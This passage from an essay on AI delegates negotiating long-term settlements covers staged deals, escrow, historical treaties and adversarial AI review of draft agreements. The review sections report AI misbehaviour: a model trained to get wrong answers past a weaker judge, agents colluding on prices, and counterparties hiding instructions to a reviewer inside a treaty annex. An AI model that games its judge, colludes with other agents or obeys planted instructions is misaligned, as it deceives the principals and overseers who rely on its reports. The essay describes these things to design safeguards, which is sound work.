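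### When half a deal is worth nothing

Unlike a strip of land, half a bridge isn't useful on its own. *Joint Projects without Commitment* (Admati and Perry, 1991) finds that partners who take turns paying for a project, and can't recover what they have paid, may fail to complete it even when it is worthwhile.

For example, suppose two powers want a monitoring system that costs 100 and is worth 80 to each of them. Once less than 80 remains to be paid, either would rather finish the system alone than abandon it. Each therefore has a reason to wait for the other to pay, and they may never begin. Admati and Perry found that this problem disappears if the partners make pledges and pay only once the pledges cover the whole cost. Escrow can achieve this if each power deposits 50 and the third party releases the money only when it holds 100.

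Forethought points out that escrow can't hold wealth nobody owns yet, which is a problem for bargains over the long-run future. This matters less if governments auction the stars, because people could put today's money in escrow and whoever wins it could spend it at the auction. Governments have auctioned new kinds of property before. The first auction of radio frequencies in the United States raised more than $600 million, although people had treated the first serious proposal for such auctions as a joke.

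Governments might instead give every citizen a certificate for a share of the stars. A family with $100,000 today and a certificate worth $10 million in the future could deposit at most 1% of what it was bargaining over. It could add to the deposit at each stage, as a builder's customer holds back part of each payment until the work is done. But the first stage would still have little security.

Two great powers also have no third party strong enough to hold their deposits. Forethought suggests that each power could install AI systems that would damage its own side if that power broke the agreement. This would work like a deposit, but each power would need to verify the other's system, and anyone who could fake a breach by a rival could trigger the rival's system against it.

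### Caps and voiding clauses

A cap on what anyone can commit limits the damage without relying on the delegate's judgment. Forethought gives the example of barring anyone from staking more than 10% of their eventual claim on future resources, so that the worst possible deals would lose them a tenth. The cap has to cover all of a person's deals together. If it reset after each deal to 10% of what they had left, seven disastrous deals would take more than half of their original claim.

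A deal that caps how much each side promises can keep most of the benefit of a full one. In Forethought's example of two powers racing for 10,000 units, each power values the race at 100 units and an even split at 5,000. If each promises the other a tenth of whatever it ends up with, the winner will have about 9,000 units and the loser about 1,000, and each power values that gamble at about 3,000. The capped deal gives them about three-fifths of the gain from an even split, because the first 1,000 units matter most to a power that might otherwise end up with almost nothing.

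The parties could also agree that a later AI model may void the deal if it finds that someone seriously misjudged the terms, given what they could have known when they signed. Poor judgment alone would then be grounds for voiding the deal, which it isn't in contract or treaty law. But the model would have to distinguish bad decisions from bad luck, because a power that agreed to share and then found that it would have won the race has an incentive to claim that somebody fooled its delegate.

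If the model wrongly voids even one fair deal in ten, leaving the winner with everything, an even split is worth only about 3,400 to each power when they sign it. Voiding a deal also helps only if someone can return what has changed hands. The parties could therefore ask the model to review the deal after every stage, while it can still stop the remaining stages.

Forethought adds that voluntary clauses won't protect the people most likely to make disastrous deals, and suggests making them compulsory for some agreements.

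### What happened in Antarctica and in arms control

Twelve governments signed *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), which reserves the continent for peaceful purposes. Seven of them claimed territory there. The treaty neither accepted nor rejected their claims, and provided that nothing a country did while the treaty was in force would strengthen or weaken them. After 30 years, any government with a vote in running the treaty could call a conference to review it. If the conference approved an amendment that failed to take effect within two years, any party could leave by giving two years' notice.

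Forethought attributes the review partly to the signatories' uncertainty about what Antarctica's resources were worth, and thinks the provision arguably made the treaty possible. Frank Klotz opened a study of American policy by warning that the treaty might face major revision, or even elimination, when the 30 years ran out in 1991. But nobody called a review conference, according to the Lowy Institute, and the treaty went 60 years without a formal amendment.

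Instead, the parties added to it in October 1991 by signing a protocol that bans mining, after Australia and France had blocked an earlier agreement on minerals. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* explains that in 2048 governments will gain only the right to request a review, and that strict conditions for lifting the ban will remain. Many people wrongly think the ban expires that year.

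The treaty has probably lasted partly because it stays in force if nobody acts. Mining in Antarctica has also never been profitable enough to give any country a strong reason to leave.

Lockwood and Thomas use nuclear disarmament as an example of why cooperation has to be gradual, since each country would like the other to destroy its weapons first. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each country to 9,150 strategic warheads after three years in force, 7,950 after five and 6,000 after seven. Each side used satellites and inspectors to check the other's reductions, and both the United States and Russia met the final limit on time in 2001.

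Later agreements were less successful. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reports that START II, signed in 1993, never took effect. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The pandemic halted inspections in 2020, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted them further. The two governments extended the treaty by five years in 2021, but it expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

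Lewis and Stein (2026) mention in *(Just Like) New START is Over* a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to avoid drastic steps for six months while they talked. The American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026 but announced no concrete agreement on nuclear arms, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. China has more than 600 warheads, and the other two countries have more than 5,000 each. China wants them to make large cuts before it accepts limits.

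START I shows that rivals can complete a staged exchange if each can see what the other is doing. It is weaker evidence about irreversible settlements, because either side could have built new warheads if the other had cheated. The end of New START shows the risk of a deal that lapses unless both sides renew it.

### Renewal when one side has grown stronger

Forethought suggests that a first deal between great powers could cover only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate over the rest near the end of that period. It also raises the main objection, that whoever has grown stronger by then will demand better terms. The second negotiation could therefore undo the insurance the first deal was meant to provide.

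How much insurance remains depends on how uneven the odds have become. Suppose two powers start with even odds of winning the race for 10,000 units. When their temporary deal ends, they replace it with a permanent one that gives each side its minimum and splits the rest equally. The last column shows what this prospect is worth to each power before it knows which of them will be ahead.

| Leader's chance of winning at renewal | Leader gets | Other side gets | Worth to each at the start |
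|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 6,989 | 3,011 | 4,587 |
| 99% | 9,560 | 440 | 2,052 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |

Renewing a temporary deal when the leader has a 90% chance of winning loses only about 8% of the value of a permanent even split. But if the powers keep signing temporary deals until one is certain to win, the loser has no protection after the last deal ends, so they need to make something permanent before then. For instance, they could guarantee each side 1,000 units from the start and renegotiate only the rest. The worst renewal would then leave one side with 9,000 and the other with 1,000, and the arrangement would be worth at least 3,000 to each at the start, much like the capped promise.

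The powers might also race for a stronger position as the renewal approaches, and Forethought warns that the original deal could then unravel. Two powers could partly address this by adapting the Antarctic Treaty's rule on territorial claims and agreeing that nothing either does during the first term will improve its claim to a larger share in the next. Growing faster would then bring no legal advantage, though a power that had grown strong enough could ignore the rule.

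Renewals also give an exploiter repeated chances. If it has a 5% chance of fooling the delegate each time, it has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten renewals. If each success affects only one of ten equal terms, the average loss is 5% of the total, the same as for one permanent deal, and a total loss is extremely unlikely. But if the first success carries over to all later terms, the average loss rises to about 24%.

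So the same default that helped preserve the Antarctic Treaty could also preserve an exploiter's gains. To deal with this, the parties could let basic rules, such as a ban on attacks, continue unless everyone agrees to change them, but have each side's concessions lapse unless its principal renews them. Principals can also improve their delegates between renewals. If the chance of fooling the delegate halved each time, an exploiter's chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts would fall to about 10%. But the exploiter would have the same time to improve its tricks.

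### Settlements that do not divide

The landowner can safely sell her field in strips only if the strips are much the same. If the first one contains the stream, the other nine are worth less to her once she has sold it, and the developer can offer less for them. Two powers dividing the solar system would have a similar problem if one early transfer let its new owner outgrow the other and take the rest by force. They could leave that transfer until last, but a cheater would then gain the most in the last stage, so they would need a much larger deposit.

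Some decisions can't be broken into trial steps. Nobody can recall or overtake a spacecraft that left for another galaxy at almost the speed of light. If it can build copies of itself when it arrives, a single launch may settle who owns that galaxy. A community also can't find out whether it would mind losing a sacred place by first giving up a tenth of it.

Staging also fails when one side gives something once and the other has to keep a promise forever. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give Russia the strategic nuclear warheads it had inherited from the Soviet Union. The transfer took about two years, and Ukraine received reactor fuel and aid in return. Russia, the United States and Britain also promised to respect Ukraine's borders, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Experts disagree about whether Ukraine could ever have used the warheads, but it had sent the last of them by June 1996, so it had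 nothing left to withhold when Russia broke its promise.

A community that traded its claims in space for permanent protection of the Earth's ecosystems would be in the same position. It could lease out the claims instead and renew the lease only while the protection continued. But by the time the lease came up for renewal, the other side might be strong enough to keep the claims anyway.

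## Whether a separate AI system can catch a bad deal

The landowner's signing program checked only the price, so it accepted a contract that let the developer's lorries cross her farm forever. A second AI system that read the whole contract might have flagged that clause. This is *adversarial review*, in which a separate system or person examines a proposed deal to find what is wrong with it. The reviewer takes no part in the talks, so it has no concessions of its own to defend and hasn't been exposed to months of the counterparty's arguments.

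### How a review could work

A principal could hold the review between the end of the talks and the vote:

1. The people who would lose most from the deal choose the reviewer once the draft is final, so the counterparty has no time to practise on a copy of it.
2. The reviewer receives the draft, the delegate's mandate, the principal's written statement of its values and the full record of the talks. It can't contact either delegate.
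3. It looks for hidden costs, missing terms and signs of manipulation, such as a claim that the delegate accepted without checking. Each objection must name a clause or message and describe the harm.
4. Someone other than the delegate checks each objection. If the reviewer doubts that the neighbour is selling his field for 205, that person phones the neighbour.
5. The vote can't go ahead until every objection has an answer. The reviewer can delay the deal but can't approve, reject or rewrite it.

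The reviewer also needs the right incentives. Suppose it earns 10 points for each fault that the checkers confirm and loses 1 for each false alarm. On average, it then gains from any objection with more than a one-in-eleven chance of being right. If it lost 10 points for each false alarm, it would gain only from objections that were more than 50% likely to be right. The smaller penalty suits a permanent settlement, because a false alarm takes a few days to check and nobody can correct a missed fault. The reviewer should earn no points when a deal goes through.

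Anthropic has tried something simpler with Claudius, an AI agent that ran a small shop. It added an AI "chief executive", Seymour Cash, that had to approve all financial decisions. According to Anthropic, discounts then fell by about 80%, and Seymour refused over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers. But The Decoder reports that Seymour approved requests for special deals eight times as often as it refused them, so much of the fall in discounts may have come from Claudius asking for fewer of them. Seymour was also in charge of the shop's revenue, so checking for bad decisions was only part of its job.

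### Why checking may be easier than negotiating

A good negotiator has to choose among thousands of possible packages, while a reviewer can stop a bad one by finding a single unacceptable clause. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found a similar gap between solving and judging in programming and logic puzzles. Models that solved 60–74% of the problems scored 76–91% when judging whether a proposed solution was right. These scores overstate how much easier judging is, since a yes-or-no answer is often right by luck.

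Missing terms are harder to find than bad ones because there is no text to flag. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) cites an American case in which a contract left out a waiver of one kind of damages. The omission led to a liability of $14.5 million, over twenty times the fee for the work.

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using AI systems to check one another through *debate*. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge, human or AI, picks the winner. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. In the early experiments that Elasky and colleagues review, debate helped most when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see, and much less when the judge had all the evidence. Legislators voting on a treaty would be somewhere in between, because they could read the treaty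 but not millions of messages between delegates. A reviewer could help them just by finding the message that mattered.

### Whether a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues had a strong model propose a solution, a critic agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model judge whether the solution was right. They compared this with letting the proposer defend its solution unopposed. The critic raised the judge's score by 7–16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two.

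The AI critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In one of the pairings where the critic didn't help, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31%, and mostly summarised the arguments in the rest. A careless legislature might likewise summarise a review instead of examining the bargain itself. One written critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing, so a principal may need only a single report.

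Debate also helped human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on unfamiliar scientific developments before and after they read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. Reading a debate between two copies of the model raised their accuracy from 41% to 58%. When a single copy argued for one answer, accuracy afterward was about 50%. A delegate that explains its own draft to voters is in the same position as the single copy.

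The improvement is smaller than it sounds because guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%, and the researchers had arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. With AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model was trained to solve mathematics problems, earning points when a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its answers. It soon learned to get wrong answers accepted, so its points went up while its accuracy went down. When the researchers added a critic that earned points for getting answers rejected, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

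But in early trials the critic learned to write longer and longer objections, and it won almost every time, whether or not the answer was wrong. Limits of up to 150 words solved this but left the critic less room to explain a fault. It would be hard, for example, to explain in 150 words what was wrong with China's most-favoured-nation clause of 1843. These problems are a good reason to reward a reviewer for faults that someone has confirmed, not for persuading the voters.

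Style can also sway people who are trying to judge fairly. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. When one side used a manipulative style of argument, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers kept only debates in which the style had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect, but a counterparty could select its arguments in the same way.

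### Different models, same mistakes

A reviewer that uses a different model from the delegate's may still not be independent, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. A reviewer may therefore be lenient towards a delegate that resembles it.

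Choosing a checker from a different developer doesn't help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers to a question. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open-weight one.

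Suppose a frontier reviewer misses 8% of bad deals and a principal adds a second reviewer. The table applies these correlations and the open-weight models' error rate of about 34%.

| Second reviewer | Misses on its own | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, with the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model from another developer | 8% | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| Small open-weight model | 34% | 2.7% | 3.6% |

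The open-weight model is a much worse reviewer, but adding it catches more bad deals because it makes different mistakes. It would also raise more false alarms. If it misjudged honest deals as often as bad ones, it would object to a third of them. The correlations between the models' mistakes might also be different for treaties than for answers to questions.

A majority vote discards much of the information a group of reviewers has. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Together they were equivalent to about two independent judges, and the best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better. In the main test, when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time, although nine independent judges would almost never all be wrong together.

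*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84% of legal questions correctly, compared with 91% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98% of the questions, so the vote discarded some correct answers. Some of those will have been lucky guesses, but a principal that investigates every specific objection could catch faults that a vote would miss. These results also weaken Adelstein's proposal to prevent a takeover by requiring models from rival developers to agree on a plan, because the models might all make the same mistake.

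### When agents work together

A large treaty might need dozens of reviewers, and groups of agents can collude. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents each tried to maximise their own profit. With a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still used the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny. Each agent gained from high prices, so the result doesn't mean that reviewers would collude with a delegate. But if both benefited from ratification, cutting off their communication might not prevent collusion.

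Dividing a treaty among reviewers is also risky. In another experiment, Anthropic gave each of four agents part of the evidence about a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew pointed to the wrong choice, so they had to pool the facts that only one of them knew to find the right one. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups using other models only 17–36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. If one reviewer reads the clause on territory and another reads the clause on energy, they may miss that the clauses are disastrous together. At least one reviewer should therefore read the whole treaty.

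Cooperation can still help with the search. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in software while sharing a forum and reviewing each other's findings. They found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. However, the group used about four times as much computing and searched more widely. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists. A principal could have some reviewers work alone and others together, since each method may find faults that the other misses.

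The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* similarly warns, based on real incidents, that individually safe agents often aren't safe as a group. If the principal plans to use fifty reviewers, testing only one is therefore not enough.

### A draft written to fool the reviewer

The reviewer has to read text that the counterparty helped write, so it may fall for whatever fooled the delegate. The counterparty could hide instructions to the reviewer in an annex, or repeat a false claim until it looks like established fact. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could have spotted the liar by comparing the reports, but nobody had warned it that any of them might be false. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the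 accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

One remedy is to show the reviewer only a table of the terms, listing who gives what to whom, when and on what conditions. That removes the persuasive passages and most places to hide an instruction. But someone has to fill in the table, and a right of way for lorries will be left out if there is no row for it. The reviewer also doesn't see the delegate's messages, where signs of manipulation would appear.

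A principal could therefore use two reviewers, one to check the table and one to check the full record. If the first objects to a concession that the second thinks is reasonable, someone should find out whether a good argument or a trick persuaded the second. Two people or programs could also make tables from the draft independently, and any difference between the tables would count as an objection.

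### Planting bad deals

A principal can test a reviewer by planting faults and counting how many it catches. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), researchers put flaws into 24 statistical models that predict patients' outcomes and had an AI system audit each model three times. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. The three misses were all on one model, whose flaw was the smallest of its type. Because the three audits of each model always agreed, they amount to only 24 separate tests, and the true detection rate could be anywhere from 80% to 99%.

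A high detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms. Roy Choudhury and colleagues planted faults in thousands of real contracts and asked older, cheaper models whether each contract contained any. On one large set, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged over 90% of the faulty contracts, but only about half of its flags were right, and the published figures imply that it also flagged roughly 95% of the sound contracts. A reviewer that flags almost every contract would be useless, though newer models may do better.

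The planted deals should look like real ones, and the reviewer shouldn't know which they are. Examiners could disguise old disasters, for instance by rewriting the most-favoured-nation clause as part of a treaty on asteroid mining. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of examples with known answers to find mistakes that several models share. If three candidate reviewers all miss the same planted clause, the principal should look for a fourth that catches it, even if it is worse overall. Like test attacks on a delegate, planted deals cover only tricks that somebody has thought of.

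### Reviews for those who would lose

The Cherokee case shows why the people who negotiate a deal shouldn't choose its reviewer. The committee of twenty at New Echota had no reason to choose a reviewer who would question its authority. John Ross and the Cherokee majority had a reason to, and their reviewer would have objected first that the committee lacked the authority to make the deal, though this might not have saved their land.

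The penalty for false alarms should apply to this reviewer too, to keep it from exaggerating. Animals, people not yet born and digital minds that don't yet exist could lose under a division of the galaxies but can't commission a review, so the principal would have to appoint a reviewer for each. Richer groups could also afford more thorough reviews, unless the principal paid for everyone's.

### When the dispute is about values

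All the tests so far involved questions with known answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) comes closest to a dispute over values, but the contested statements about COVID-19 that people judged in it were each either true or false. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser that argued for the right answer half the time slightly reduced it. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their results would apply to questions that nobody can easily check.

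A reviewer can still help in a dispute over values by finding the factual questions inside it. In the environmentalists' deal to preserve half of the Earth's ecosystems, the reviewer can work out how much wilderness each way of measuring "half" would leave. It can compare the draft treaty with the statement the community wrote before the talks, and point out that only the treaty mentions a simulated forest. It can also ask members whether they would still accept the deal in situations they may not have considered.

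A separate AI reviewer can't prove that the deal is a bad trade. If the delegate has talked the members into accepting simulated forests, the reviewer can show them when their view changed and which messages came before that, but not whether the change was a mistake. Asking ten other AI models wouldn't settle the question, since they might agree only because their developers trained them in similar ways.

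A community can test an AI reviewer by planting a clause that contradicts the community's written values and seeing whether the reviewer notices. It can't test the values themselves this way, because it has no known correct answer to compare them with. Where members disagree about values, each faction could have its own reviewer describe what the faction would give up under the deal. Voters would then at least know what they disagreed about before they made the decision permanent.
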